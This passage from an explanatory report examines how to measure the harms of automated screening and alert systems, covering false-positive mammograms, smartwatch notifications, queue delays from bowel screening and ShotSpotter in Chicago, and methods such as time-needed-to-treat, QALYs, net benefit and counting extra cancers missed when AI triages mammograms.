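A false positive can also affect whether people return for screening. Wang and colleagues summarise a 2024 American analysis of more than 3.5 million mammograms by Diana Miglioretti and colleagues. In that analysis, 77% of women returned after a true negative, compared with 67% after a false positive with a recommendation for biopsy and 61% after a false positive with a request to come back within months. Some women in this last group may have felt that the extra mammogram made the next routine one less urgent.

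The effect is smaller elsewhere and has not always been negative. The British review found that women were only 3% less likely to return after a false positive. An earlier review, Brewer, Salz and Lillie (2007), *Systematic Review*, found that after a false positive American women were more likely to return, Canadian women were less likely, and European women were no more or less likely. The new American analysis is far larger, so it is the better guide to current American practice. Stated intentions are a poor substitute for attendance records, since 98% of the women Gram and colleagues interviewed said they would attend again.

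*Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* notes that women's risk of breast cancer is higher for at least ten years after a false positive, so not returning for screening matters more for them than for others. Wang and colleagues also report that women who did not return had three times the odds of an interval cancer. That figure exaggerates the danger, because screening cannot find cancer in a woman who does not attend, so any cancer she is diagnosed with will be found between rounds.

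Screening can also give false reassurance. Someone with a clear scan may ignore a new cough, and a questionnaire would record their calm as a benefit. A better measure is the time between first symptom and first visit to a doctor, among people whose cancer appeared after a negative test. The comparison group should come from a randomised trial, since people who attend screening may be quicker to see a doctor anyway. For the Dutch skin cancer app, the only evidence on this so far is the small pilot study of patients' intentions. Claims for benign lesions rose in the trial, so on average the app sent more people to the doctor than it kept away, though a few people with a dangerous mole could still have stayed at home.

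### Invitations, apps and smartwatches

Evaluators know less about the effects of automated contact. The Apple Heart Study, published in 2019, enrolled about 419,000 people whose watches checked for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. The software notified 2,161 of them. The planned outcomes were whether a heart monitor confirmed the rhythm and whether people contacted a doctor, but did not include distress. Over a third of the people notified did not answer a survey, and 57% of those who did had contacted a doctor outside the study.

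In 2024, Lindsey Rosman and colleagues surveyed 172 American patients with atrial fibrillation. About a fifth of those with a wearable device reported anxiety after notifications. These patients were already ill, and anxious people may be more likely to buy a watch, so the survey cannot show how much anxiety the notifications caused. Researchers could measure this in a trial by randomly choosing whose watches have notifications switched on and sending everyone the same questionnaire. The trial would also cover people who never receive a notification but keep checking their watches.

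Researchers have studied invitations a little more. Bonney and colleagues cite a Danish comparison that found no evidence of harm from being invited to bowel screening, while Brodersen and Siersma cite studies in which some women reported distress after an invitation to breast screening. Many programmes record only uptake. The claims study of the skin cancer app measured more than uptake among its users, but it did not measure how the offer affected the other 99% of the 2.2 million people invited.

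The effect was probably tiny for almost everyone, but the number of people was large. If one person in 1,000 worried for a week, that would be 2,200 weeks of worry, or about 500 person-months. To measure this, an insurer could send the invitations in random order over two months and give a general health survey that doesn't mention the app to both those already invited and those still waiting. Detecting a rise in worry about skin cancer from 1.0% to 1.1% would take about 163,000 replies from each group, so a realistic survey could only set an upper limit on the harm.

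## Measuring delays and lost care for other people

Questionnaires go to people a programme has invited, tested or flagged, so they miss other patients who wait longer because of the programme. To measure this displaced care, evaluators have to look in the records of the clinic, hospital or police force whose staff handle the flags.

### Why a little extra demand can cause a long wait

The M/M/1 queue is the simplest mathematical model of a waiting line. Suppose a clinic has room for μ patients a week and receives λ referrals a week. The mean wait, in weeks, is

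mean wait = λ / [μ × (μ − λ)]

If a clinic has 100 slots and 90 referrals a week, the wait is 90 / (100 × 10), or 0.09 weeks, which is about 15 hours. If an automated programme then sends the clinic eight more patients a week, the wait becomes 98 / (100 × 2), or 0.49 weeks, which is about three and a half days. A 9% rise in demand has made the wait more than five times as long.

The wait grows so much because the clinic now has two spare slots a week instead of ten. Referrals arrive unevenly, and weeks with more than 100 create a backlog that the clinic can clear only by using spare slots in later weeks.

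The model assumes that referrals arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that one clinician sees patients in order of arrival, that appointment lengths follow an exponential distribution, and that no patient gives up waiting. Most of these assumptions fail in real clinics. If every appointment took the same time, waits would be half as long, though they would still grow more than fivefold. Patients who give up shorten the queue but lose their care altogether. Managers may add evening sessions, which shifts the harm from longer waits to higher costs or tired staff. The model therefore gives a good idea of how steeply waits can rise but predicts the wait at any particular clinic poorly.

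The formula also assumes the queue has had time to settle. By a standard measure, 1 / (√μ − √λ)², settling takes about four weeks with 90 referrals a week and about two years with 98. With 98, an evaluator who measured waiting times three months after launch would see only part of the eventual delay. Above 100 referrals a week, the queue never settles, and at 102 the backlog grows by about 100 patients a year.

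The order in which staff see people determines who is delayed. This table extends the example to a clinic that sees flagged patients first.

| Situation | Mean wait for ordinary patients | Mean wait for flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 0.09 weeks | No flagged patients |
| With the programme, in order of arrival | 0.49 weeks | 0.49 weeks |
| With the programme, flagged patients first | 0.53 weeks | 0.01 weeks |

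In the last row, the service would look excellent in the programme's own records, with waits of under two hours. The delay appears only in the records of the 90 ordinary patients. Each flagged patient uses one slot but adds about five weeks to the other patients' combined waiting time.

Evaluators need to know when each request was made, how urgent it was and when staff dealt with it. They need these records for everyone who uses the service, starting well before the automated system launches. They should also count people who give up and people who are still waiting. If a hospital averages the waits of only the patients it saw this month, it leaves out someone who has waited a year and still has no appointment.

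### Bowel screening and the wait for a colonoscopy

In 2000, the United Kingdom began a pilot of bowel cancer screening in parts of Scotland and England. People aged 50 to 69 received a kit to detect hidden blood in their stool, and those who tested positive were eligible for a colonoscopy. For *Impact of UK Colorectal Cancer Screening Pilot on hospital diagnostic services*, Price, Campbell and colleagues (2005) collected data from seven hospitals. Investigating positive tests increased the number of colonoscopies by 31% in Scotland and 21% in England, and demand from patients with symptoms rose as well. Their average wait went from 10 weeks to nearly 18 at times.

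The organisers wanted screening patients to have their colonoscopy within two to four weeks. According to the UK CRC Screening Pilot Evaluation Team's *Evaluation of the UK Colorectal Cancer Screening Pilot* (2003), hospitals could not meet this target even with extra money for screening sessions, so the organisers stopped sending invitations until waits came down. In one Scottish hospital's area, the pause lasted nine months. Pausing invitations could protect screening patients from long waits, but patients with symptoms kept arriving. At Ninewells Hospital in Tayside, patients with symptoms waited much longer than screening patients. In Grampian, the gap was also wide, but sometimes screening patients waited longer.

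The pilot does not show that screening caused the whole eight-week increase. The evaluators compared the same hospitals before and after launch, but did not compare them with hospitals outside the pilot. Consultants told them that doctors were also using colonoscopy more often in place of barium enemas, an older X-ray test, which would have lengthened the queue even without screening. The English data on waits were incomplete, and the Scottish data did not separate urgent patients from routine ones. Still, 20% to 30% more colonoscopies probably lengthened waits at hospitals already under pressure.

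All the surgeons and physicians the evaluators surveyed said that colonoscopy quality had improved during the pilot, partly through better training. This presumably also benefited patients with symptoms.

*The UK colorectal cancer screening pilot* reports that the second round of screening in England increased the workloads of the two main hospitals by about 14% and 28%, much as the first round had.

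The evaluation team also estimated that, for men aged 60, the programme cost £6,623 for each additional year of healthy life. Doubling the cost of a colonoscopy raised this only to £7,263, but that calculation does not capture the delay to other patients when no slots are left. The team acknowledged that economic studies of bowel screening had not examined how far it "crowds out" other services.

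In Australia's pilot, referrals for colonoscopy from the target age group exceeded the number of positive tests by up to 50%, partly because the publicity made people think about their symptoms and family history. A planner who expected 1,000 referrals from 1,000 positive tests could therefore get 1,500, and the programme's list of positive tests would not include the other 500. Publicity also seems to have raised demand in Britain. *Impact of the United Kingdom National Bowel Cancer Awareness Campaign on Colorectal Services* found that urgent referrals to one hospital rose by 47% after a campaign in 2012, compared with the same months of the previous year. Some of those people will have needed a colonoscopy, but the extra demand takes up slots whether or not they did.

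### Whether longer waits make patients sicker

A study from Fremantle Hospital in Western Australia seems to suggest that waiting does little damage. It covered 1,632 outpatients who had a colonoscopy between November 2003 and October 2005, before Australia's national screening programme began. The median wait was 113 days for moderately urgent patients and 258 days for the least urgent, both longer than the hospital's guidelines allowed. Among cancer patients in these two groups, those with late-stage disease had waited a median of 51 days and those with early-stage disease 43 days, a difference that was not statistically significant.

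The study's two groups included only 22 people with cancer, far too few to settle the question. Suppose 40% of cancers are late-stage when patients have a prompt colonoscopy. By the formula for sample size, 22 cancers would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if delay raised that share to about 90%. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take about 770 cancers, and Fremantle would need 70 years to see that many cases.

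Triage makes the result even harder to interpret. Specialists could move patients who looked ill ahead of others in the same urgency group, so some people with advanced cancer may have had short waits because their cancer was advanced. That would hide any harm from waiting. The results are consistent with waiting causing anything from no harm to substantial harm.

A much larger study does find a link between delay and cancer, but for delays far longer than the extra eight weeks in the British pilot. *Development and evaluation of a risk assessment tool to improve clinical triage* cites an analysis of 70,124 people with positive stool tests. Those who had their colonoscopy more than ten months later had 1.5 to 2.3 times the odds of cancer and 2.0 to 3.2 times the odds of advanced disease. However, people who put off a colonoscopy may differ in other ways from those who have one promptly.

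For a delay of about that length, *Optimizing Urgent Suspected Colon Cancer Referrals and Reducing Colonoscopy Wait Times* cites a 2020 estimate that waiting two months longer after an urgent cancer referral shortens life by 0.0 to 0.7 years per patient, depending on age and type of tumour. For 1,000 patients, the total loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to 700 years. Many people who wait for a colonoscopy are at lower risk than patients with an urgent referral, so even the middle of that range could be too high for them. Evaluators should therefore report the delay, here 8,000 patient-weeks, and give any estimate of its effect on health separately.

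### Gunshot detectors in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones on buildings and street lights. Software picks out sounds that resemble gunfire and calculates where they came from. A human reviewer then checks the recording, and the police send officers to the spot. Chicago installed the system in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. The city gave alerts the same priority as the most urgent 911 calls, so officers had to respond at once.

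Cities often judge gunshot detection systems by how fast police reach gunfire. Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, studied what happened to other people who called 911, using a difference-in-differences comparison based on the technology's staggered rollout. For calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers took 13% longer to arrive, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%.

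An earlier draft of the same paper, Topper and Ferrazares (2024), gives almost the same percentages for all top-priority 911 calls and explains in detail the analysis, which used 3.6 million calls from 2016 to 2022. On average, callers waited 4.7 minutes for dispatch and 12.9 minutes for an officer to arrive, so the delays were about one minute for dispatch and just under two minutes for arrival. About 3% of calls led to an arrest, so a 9% fall means roughly one fewer arrest for every 400 calls.

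If the covered districts each had about the average number of top-priority calls, 73 a day, these small delays added up to 25 extra hours of waiting a day across all callers, and the police made about two fewer arrests a day. The alerts also led to some arrests. From 2019 to 2022, about 2.2% of alerts led to one, or one or two arrests a day. But total gun-related arrests in the covered districts did not change significantly, so the police might have made some of those arrests without the alerts.

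The pattern of the delays suggests that they occurred because alerts took up officers' time. On days when a district had fewer officers than usual, dispatch was 27% slower and arrival 17% later, compared with 14% and 8% on better-staffed days. Between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m., when alerts were least common, arrival times hardly changed. Within covered districts, each additional alert in a day was associated with another six seconds before dispatch and eight seconds before arrival. This is weaker evidence, since days with more gunfire may be busier in other ways.

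The analysis has some weaknesses. Arrival times were missing for about 45% of calls, while dispatch times were complete, so the dispatch estimate is more reliable. Chicago put the sensors first in the districts with the most gun violence. Waits had shown no sign of diverging in the year before installation, and the results did not depend on any single district or on the pandemic year of 2020. But when Topper and Ferrazares left out the ten districts that never had sensors, the estimates stayed positive but were no longer statistically significant. The finding therefore relies on comparing more violent districts with less violent ones over several years.

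The size of the effect is also somewhat surprising, because Topper and Ferrazares estimate that alerts took up only about 75 officer-hours a day, or about 0.5% of the hours officers worked in the covered districts. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) raises a similar doubt, noting that in 2024 Chicago had 2,000 to 3,000 alerts a month without a matching 911 call, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 top-priority calls.

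The queue model is a partial answer to this objection. If the officers who respond to calls are busy 80% of the time and alerts add 4% to their work, the model predicts waits 24% longer. A police district has many patrol cars, so the model is only a rough guide, but it shows that a small increase in work can cause a much larger increase in waiting. The relevant share is also probably well above 0.5%, because many officers on duty are not free to answer calls, and because alerts are concentrated in the evening and at night.

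Topper and Ferrazares's estimate that Chicago would need 36% more officers to remove the delay is less convincing. They derived it by comparing days with more and fewer officers on duty. If commanders schedule more officers when they expect trouble, the comparison will understate how much each additional officer reduces delays, and the estimate will be too high.

The study also does not show that anyone died because of the delays. Some deaths are plausible, but nobody has counted them. Police arrived 69 seconds later at calls for emergency medical services, and ambulance crews have to wait for them if the scene may be dangerous. Topper and Ferrazares cite research in which each extra minute of response time raised mortality by 8% to 17%. But that research looked at how quickly the medical services responded, not the police, and crews do not have to wait for the police at every call.

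### After the sensors were switched off

Chicago ended its ShotSpotter contract in September 2024. If alerts had delayed responses to other calls, those responses should have become faster once the alerts stopped. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, published in May 2026, reports that they did. In areas that had had sensors, police reached top-priority calls 4.2 minutes faster, not counting calls about gunshots. Responses also became faster elsewhere, so the difference in improvement between the areas is a better measure of the effect of ending the alerts.

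| Periods compared | Areas that had sensors | Other areas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and after the shutdown | 4.2 minutes faster | 2.0 minutes faster | 2.2 minutes |
| First nine months of 2024 and of 2025 | 2.36 minutes faster | 1.10 minutes faster | 1.26 minutes |

SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* criticizes this analysis. SoundThinking sells ShotSpotter, but some of its objections are right. The headline figure of 4.2 minutes includes a citywide improvement. The first comparison is also between a spring and summer with sensors and an autumn and winter without them, and police are busier in warm weather, probably especially in violent areas.

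SoundThinking says that a year-on-year comparison would have shown almost no effect, but the Justice Project's year-on-year figures show a difference of 1.26 minutes. That is close to the delay of about 1.7 minutes that Topper and Ferrazares found when the sensors were introduced. SoundThinking also describes the change between summer and winter as a yearly pattern in Chicago, but the monthly figures it prints cover only one year, which is not enough to separate the effect of the season from that of the shutdown.

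Leaving out gunshot calls is reasonable if the aim is to measure harm to other callers, so the company's complaint about it is mistaken in that case. To find out whether domestic violence victims waited longer, an evaluator should look at calls like theirs. City Journal, though otherwise critical of the analysis, agrees that there is nothing wrong with studying these calls separately.

The objection that the areas are too different is partly right. Lasting differences between them would not matter, but their response times may have been changing at different rates. Violent crime fell by 11.3% in the areas that had had sensors, and if it fell by less elsewhere, the drop would have freed more of officers' time in the areas that had had sensors. The Justice Project also gives no margins of error. Its result fits the earlier study but would be weak evidence on its own.

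To defend ShotSpotter, SoundThinking cites six studies showing that police respond faster to gunfire when they use it. It also cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab estimate that the system saved about 85 lives a year in Chicago, which the researchers considered roughly 75% likely to be right. A city deciding whether to buy the system should take these benefits seriously, but none of this research shows how long other callers waited.

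### Durham and Detroit

Cook and Soliman (2024), in *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*, studied one of the systems on SoundThinking's list, a year-long pilot in three square miles of Durham, North Carolina. They compared the pilot area with the rest of the city, before and after launch. The median response time to reports of gunfire fell by 130 seconds in the pilot area and 56 seconds elsewhere, so they attribute the 74-second difference to ShotSpotter. The comparison area was essential because Durham also gave all reports of gunfire in the city a higher priority on launch day.

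Cook and Soliman thought that any delay to other calls in Durham was likely to be small, but they did not measure it. The pilot produced 825 alerts with no matching 911 call, which raised the number of second-priority calls in the city by about 2%. Their judgement is plausible, but a count of alerts cannot establish it. In the queue model, giving 2% more work to officers who are busy 80% of the time makes callers wait 11% longer. Cook and Soliman also write that they "do not endorse" the Chicago findings, but they give no reason.

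Durham also responded less urgently, treating alerts as second-priority calls and sending two cars without sirens, while Chicago gave them top priority. A low delay in Durham would therefore not show that Chicago's estimate is wrong. Cook and Soliman suggest reducing the burden further by sending one car instead of two to some alerts, since officers confirmed a shooting in only 9% of the cases where nobody had called 911.

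Detroit is more like Chicago. Its police also give every alert top priority, according to Route Fifty's *As Detroit weighs renewal, ShotSpotter data raises cost-benefit questions* (2026). Davis et al., in *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology*, compared areas of Detroit that got sensors in March 2021 with areas that got them in October 2022. Gunshot-related calls rose by 322%, but police travel times did not change significantly.

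Travel time is a poor measure of this harm because it leaves out the wait before a dispatcher finds a free officer. In Chicago, about 60% of the delay came before dispatch. In Detroit, top-priority calls unrelated to gunshots fell by 10.4%, which would have freed some officers to answer the remaining calls faster. If the same patrol cars served both the treated and comparison areas, calls in the comparison areas would have been delayed too, and comparing the two would have hidden some of the delay.

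Findings from other American cities differ. A researcher who analysed Detroit police records told BridgeDetroit that the team had found no difference in officers' response times. A University of Michigan fact sheet (2026) cites a 2023 Houston Chronicle analysis that found delays in Houston. Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* argues that the system's trade-offs depend on whether a police department has the capacity to respond to alerts. That would help explain the mixed results, and it fits the larger delays in Chicago on days when fewer officers were on duty.

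| Claim | Best evidence | How well the design supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts delayed other emergency calls in Chicago | Topper and Ferrazares: staggered rollout | Well for the direction, less well for the size |
| Other calls got faster because Chicago removed the sensors | UChicago Justice Project: before and after, with other areas for comparison | Weakly |
| Police reached gunfire faster in Durham | Cook and Soliman: pilot area and rest of city | Fairly well |
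| Alerts hardly delayed other calls in Durham | Cook and Soliman: count of extra alerts | Not tested |
| Alerts did not delay other calls in Detroit | Davis et al.: areas with earlier and later sensors | Only for travel time |

### Estimating staff time before launch

The Chicago findings appeared years after the city had installed the sensors. Planners can make a rough estimate of the burden before launch. In 2023, Minna Johansson, Gordon Guyatt and Victor Montori proposed that people who write medical guidelines should calculate the "time needed to treat", which is the clinician time required to improve the outcome for one person. It builds on the number needed to treat, the number of people who must receive an intervention for one of them to benefit:

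time needed to treat = number needed to treat × clinician time per person

Planners can also add up the time for everyone eligible and compare it with all the clinician time available.

The earlier example of a test for 100,000 people shows how this would work for an automated programme. The test flagged 5,425 people, of whom 450 had the condition. Suppose a doctor spends 40 minutes on each flagged person, early treatment helps one in ten people with the condition, and the area's doctors have 75,000 hours a year for patients.

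| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' time for all flags | 5,425 × 40 minutes | 3,617 hours |
| People helped | 450 / 10 | 45 |
| Time needed to treat | 3,617 / 45 | 80 hours |
| Share of doctors' time | 3,617 / 75,000 | 4.8% |

Eighty hours of a doctor's time may be worth spending to save a life, but perhaps not to slightly improve someone's blood pressure. Either way, the figure lets planners compare the programme with other things the doctor could do in those hours.

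Planners can then put the last row into the queue model. If the doctors' time was 90% full before launch, it would be about 95% full afterwards, and waits would roughly double. If publicity increased referrals by 50%, as it did at times in Australia, the programme would take 7.2% of the doctors' time and waits would be almost four times as long as before launch. These figures are rough, but a manager could see from them that the programme needs more staff or a slower start.

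Irish planners made a similar calculation for colonoscopies. *Using resource modelling to inform decision making and service planning* estimated that the most cost-effective form of bowel screening would require 11,000 to 15,000 more colonoscopies a year, an increase of 25% to 34% on the 44,000 that Ireland's public system paid for in 2008. More than 2,300 people had already been waiting over three months for one.

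The result depends on the denominator. Dividing the time spent on Chicago's alerts by all officer hours gives 0.5%, which would have suggested that any delay was too small to notice. A better calculation would have counted only officers who were available for calls during the hours when most alerts arrive.

Laboratory staff or scanners may be scarcer than clinicians' time. The planners of the British bowel pilot provided for extra colonoscopy sessions but underestimated the work for pathologists, who received about 200 additional specimens a month. One pathologist estimated that his workload had grown by 25% to 30%. Planners should therefore repeat the calculation for each laboratory, scanner and group of staff whose workload the flags will increase.

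## Combining the counts, reporting them and monitoring after launch

A manager deciding whether to run a programme may now have a count of cases found, an estimate of distress in person-months and an estimate of how much longer other patients waited. These figures come from different studies and use different units, so the manager first needs to see them side by side.

### One table for the whole programme

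A useful table of benefits and harms uses the same number of people, period and comparison in every row. A base of 1,000 people suits common outcomes, and 10,000 suits rarer ones. Each entry gives the difference the programme makes, with a range. If nobody measured an outcome, the entry should read "not measured", because readers tend to take a blank for a zero.

An observed count of zero needs a range too. If none of *n* people has a particular complication, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. For example, if follow-up tests cause no serious complications among 5,425 flagged people, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,800.

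The table below extends the earlier example of a test that flagged 5,425 of 100,000 people, 4,975 of them wrongly. Suppose the evaluator also followed 100,000 similar people who did not have the test. Over a year, 15.5 per 10,000 people in the tested group became seriously ill from the condition, compared with 20 per 10,000 in the untested group.

| Outcome per 10,000 people tested | Estimate | Range | Basis |
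|---|---|---|---|
| Serious illnesses prevented | 4.5 | 0.8 to 8.2 | Comparison group |
| People flagged in error | 498 | 484 to 511 | Programme log and follow-up tests |
| People overdiagnosed | 5 | 0 to 15 | Model with an assumed lead time |
| Serious complications of follow-up | 0 | 0 to 0.3 | Hospital records |
| Person-months of serious distress | 540 | 400 to 700 | Questionnaires |
| Doctors' time | 362 hours | 271 to 452 hours | 30 to 50 minutes per flag |
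| Longer waits for other patients | Not measured | Not measured | None |
| Deaths from all causes | 2 fewer | 11 fewer to 7 more | Comparison group |

The rows can't simply be added up because they overlap. A person flagged in error may also be distressed and take up a doctor's time. The last row does not show that the programme saves lives, because its range includes seven extra deaths. The manager can use the row on waits to decide which measurement to pay for next.

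Published evidence on AI in breast screening would fill such a table unevenly. *Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes* (2025) reviewed 31 studies with more than two million screening examinations. It looked for data on accuracy, cancers detected, recalls and workload. Several major studies had incomplete follow-up for interval cancers.

### Weighing unlike harms

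Radiology Business' *Risk-based screening strategy averts more breast cancer deaths, reduces false positives* describes a modelling study in which some schedules based on women's risk averted about 6% more deaths than screening by age. Risk-based schedules also produced 13% fewer false positives. A schedule that does better on both counts is preferable, with no need to weigh one against the other, unless it does worse on some other count.

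More often, a programme brings both gains and losses. The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC), which advises the four UK governments, keeps them separate. It considers deaths and illness prevented alongside harms, equity, acceptability, feasibility and cost (*UK National Screening Committee position statement on surrogate outcomes in cancer screening*). In March 2026, it advised against screening all men for prostate cancer, concluding that this was likely to do more harm than good (UK NSC, 2026). The main harms were incontinence and impotence after unnecessary biopsies or treatment. The committee recommended a test every two years for men aged 45 to 61 who have both a harmful variant of the BRCA2 gene and a family history of certain cancers. It considered the balance of benefit and harm for Black men uncertain.

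Readers of such a decision can see which harms mattered, but not how many cases of incontinence the committee would accept to prevent one death. Two committees could therefore disagree over the same table without being able to say exactly where they differ.

Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) make the weights explicit. A QALY is a year of life multiplied by a score for its quality, from 0 for a state as bad as death to 1 for full health. Suppose that preventing a serious illness gains two QALYs, a year of serious distress costs 0.1 and overdiagnosis costs 0.5 per person. For the invented programme, the sum per 10,000 people is:

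| | Calculation | QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| Serious illness prevented | 4.5 × 2 | +9.0 |
| Distress | 45 years × 0.1 | −4.5 |
| Overdiagnosis | 5 × 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Total | | +2.0 |

If a year of serious distress is counted as a loss of 0.2 QALYs instead of 0.1, the total becomes −2.5, a net harm instead of a net benefit. The longer waits also count as zero in this total because nobody measured them. The cost-effectiveness estimate for the British bowel screening pilot had the same gap.

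Bretthauer, Wieszczy and colleagues (2023) write in *Estimated Lifetime Gained With Cancer Screening Tests* that QALYs are difficult to measure and interpret. They cite recent Norwegian estimates suggesting that modern mammography screening may take away more QALYs than it adds.

### An exchange rate for false alarms

Net benefit is simpler. It needs only one exchange rate, *R*, which is the number of false alarms someone would accept to find one more case:

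net benefit = cases found − (false alarms / *R*)

The rate also implies that follow-up is worthwhile only when the chance of having the condition is above 1 / (*R* + 1). Someone who would accept 20 false alarms per case should want follow-up whenever that chance is above 4.8%.

The invented programme finds 45 cases per 10,000 people and raises 498 false alarms. Suppose that with a stricter threshold it would find 35 cases and raise 100 false alarms.

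| False alarms accepted per case found | Net benefit, original threshold | Net benefit, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5 | +25 |
| 20 | +20 | +30 |
| 50 | +35 | +33 |

The original programme does more harm than good at a rate of 10 and more good than harm at 20, with the change at about 11. Its threshold is better than the alternative only above a rate of about 40, because it finds ten more cases but raises 398 more false alarms.

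Net benefit can mislead because it counts an overdiagnosed case the same as one in which early treatment prevents serious illness. In this example, treatment helps one in ten people with the condition, so accepting 20 false alarms per case found means accepting 200 per person helped. Many people who would agree to 20 per case found might refuse 200 per person helped. The formula also leaves out everyone who was never flagged.

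A Spanish study shows how the exchange rate applies to a real system. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, software took over about two-thirds of the reading. Radiologists and software together found 15% more cancers and recalled nearly 15% more women, and the positive predictive value stayed the same. Suppose the service had previously found 5 cancers among 50 recalls per 1,000 women, or nine false alarms per cancer. The extra recalls would also bring nine false alarms per extra cancer. Anyone who accepted the old rate should accept the new recalls, provided that the extra cancers matter as much as the old ones. If a larger share of the extra cancers are overdiagnosed, each useful detection comes with more harm than before.

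People will disagree about the acceptable rate of false alarms per case found, so an evaluator should publish the separate rows and the rate at which the verdict changes. Readers can then decide whether they would accept more than 11 false alarms per case found and see how close the decision is.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

When software decides which people need no further attention, its main harm is a missed case. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) set out a way to count missed cases when radiologists no longer read mammograms that software scores as low-risk. They used Mirai, an open-source program, to score 114,229 past mammograms from one American centre. Doctors had found breast cancer within a year of 864 of these mammograms, so the researchers could simulate the effect of any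 threshold for low risk.

They first count the cancers among the mammograms that the software rules out. They then subtract those that radiologists had missed as well, since the software makes no difference to these women. Finally, they allow for radiologists finding some cancers they used to miss, because they have fewer mammograms to read and a larger share of those contain cancer. So

extra missed cancers = cancers ruled out that radiologists had caught − *s* × cancers kept that radiologists had missed

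where *s* is the share of previously missed cancers that radiologists would now catch. Nobody knows its true value, so Bernstein and colleagues tried several.

| | Lower threshold (0.05) | Higher threshold (0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms no radiologist reads | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| Extra missed cancers if *s* is 10% | 17 | 134 |
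| Extra missed cancers if *s* is 30% | −9 | 121 |
| Extra missed cancers if *s* is 70% | −60 | 95 |

The paper's main result is that radiologists could skip 36% of mammograms without missing more cancers overall. This assumes *s* is 30%, and at that value the paper's counts give nine fewer missed cancers. To break even, radiologists would have to catch 30 (23%) of the 129 previously missed cancers that the software would still send them. If *s* is 10%, they would miss 17 more cancers at the same threshold. Bernstein and colleagues state that the 30% is only illustrative. They suggest that regulators could measure *s* in a study where radiologists read the same images with and without the software, then set the threshold at the break-even point.

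The higher threshold would have spared 5,803 of the 9,176 women without cancer whom radiologists had recalled. The paper says less about these false alarms, on the grounds that 98% to 99% of the mammograms kept for radiologists show no cancer at either threshold, but that percentage doesn't measure how many false alarms are avoided. With *s* at 30%, the higher threshold would avoid 48 false alarms for each extra cancer missed. Someone who would accept more than 48 false alarms to find a cancer should reject it, unless the radiologists' time it saves is worth enough to change the answer. It could also avoid fewer false alarms in practice, since Bernstein and colleagues warn that radiologists may recall more of the remaining women if they expect cancer to be more common among them.

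Bernstein and colleagues also criticise an earlier proposal to judge such software by expected utility, which combines benefits and harms using a numerical value for each outcome. They rightly argue that these values are hard to define or justify, but choosing the break-even point also implies the judgement that no amount of saved time or avoided false alarms is worth one more missed cancer.

### Counting deaths from all causes

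Counting total deaths avoids weighing different harms and benefits against each other, because a death counts the same whether it results from cancer, surgery for a harmless tumour or an infection after a biopsy. The count can also include deaths from displaced care if the trial compares clinics or areas that do not share staff.

A trial needs far more people to detect a change in total deaths than the same change in deaths from the target disease. Suppose screening cuts deaths from the target disease from 5 to 4 per 1,000. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a trial needs about 70,000 people in each group to detect this. If screening has no other effect on deaths, and total deaths were 100 per 1,000, they fall to 99. Detecting this drop takes about 1.4 million people per group because chance variation in deaths from other causes obscures it.

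Even trials that measure deaths from a single cancer are slow. *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* notes that the American lung trial enrolled more than 50,000 people and followed them for over seven years. UK NSC's *Experts discuss the challenges of using surrogate endpoints in cancer screening* (2025) treats deaths from the target cancer as the outcome screening studies should measure.

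Advocates of counting all deaths argue that organisations that promote screening as a way to save lives should have to show that it helps people live longer. Treatment can kill, and someone saved from cancer may die at about the same time from heart disease, which has many of the same causes. Critics reply that trials large enough to show this are unattainable and that the demand misunderstands the purpose of screening. One critic quoted by Medical Brief said that screening "was never designed to increase longevity" but to prevent premature deaths from cancer.

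Bretthauer and colleagues tested the claim by combining results from 18 randomised trials with 2.1 million people in total and at least nine years of follow-up.

| Test | Follow-up | Relative risk of death from any cause (95% interval) | Published gain in days of life (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 13 years | 1.00 (0.95 to 1.04) | 0 (−190 to 237) |
| Sigmoidoscopy (lower bowel) | 15 years | 0.98 (0.95 to 1.00) | 110 (0 to 274) |
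| Colonoscopy (whole bowel) | 10 years | 0.99 (0.96 to 1.04) | 37 (−146 to 146) |
| Stool test every two years | 15 years | 1.00 (0.99 to 1.01) | 0 (−55 to 55) |
| PSA test | 10 years | 0.99 (0.98 to 1.01) | 37 (−37 to 73) |
| Lung CT for smokers and former smokers | 10 years | 0.97 (0.88 to 1.08) | 107 (−286 to 430) |

They concluded that the evidence does not support the claim that common screening tests extend life, except possibly for sigmoidoscopy.

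The figures in days are much too large, whether they show a gain or a loss. Bretthauer and colleagues multiplied the length of follow-up by the relative fall in deaths, so a 2% fall over 15 years became a gain of 110 days. But a 2% lower risk of death lengthens life by much less than 2%, because most people survive the 15 years with or without screening. Sigmoidoscopy prevented about three deaths per 1,000 people during follow-up. If those three people gained an average of seven or eight years within the period, the gain is about eight days per person screened. Counting life after the trial would raise that figure, but modelling studies that Bretthauer and colleagues cite estimate a gain of only 15 days.

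This error does not affect the relative risks, but they are too imprecise to show that screening fails. Their confidence intervals are compatible with no benefit, but also with the falls in total deaths mentioned earlier (1.6% in breast trials and 5.1% in lung trials), which would result from preventing a fifth of deaths from the target cancer. Bretthauer and colleagues acknowledge that no cancer screening trial has been large enough to show an effect on total deaths, and they do not recommend abandoning all screening.

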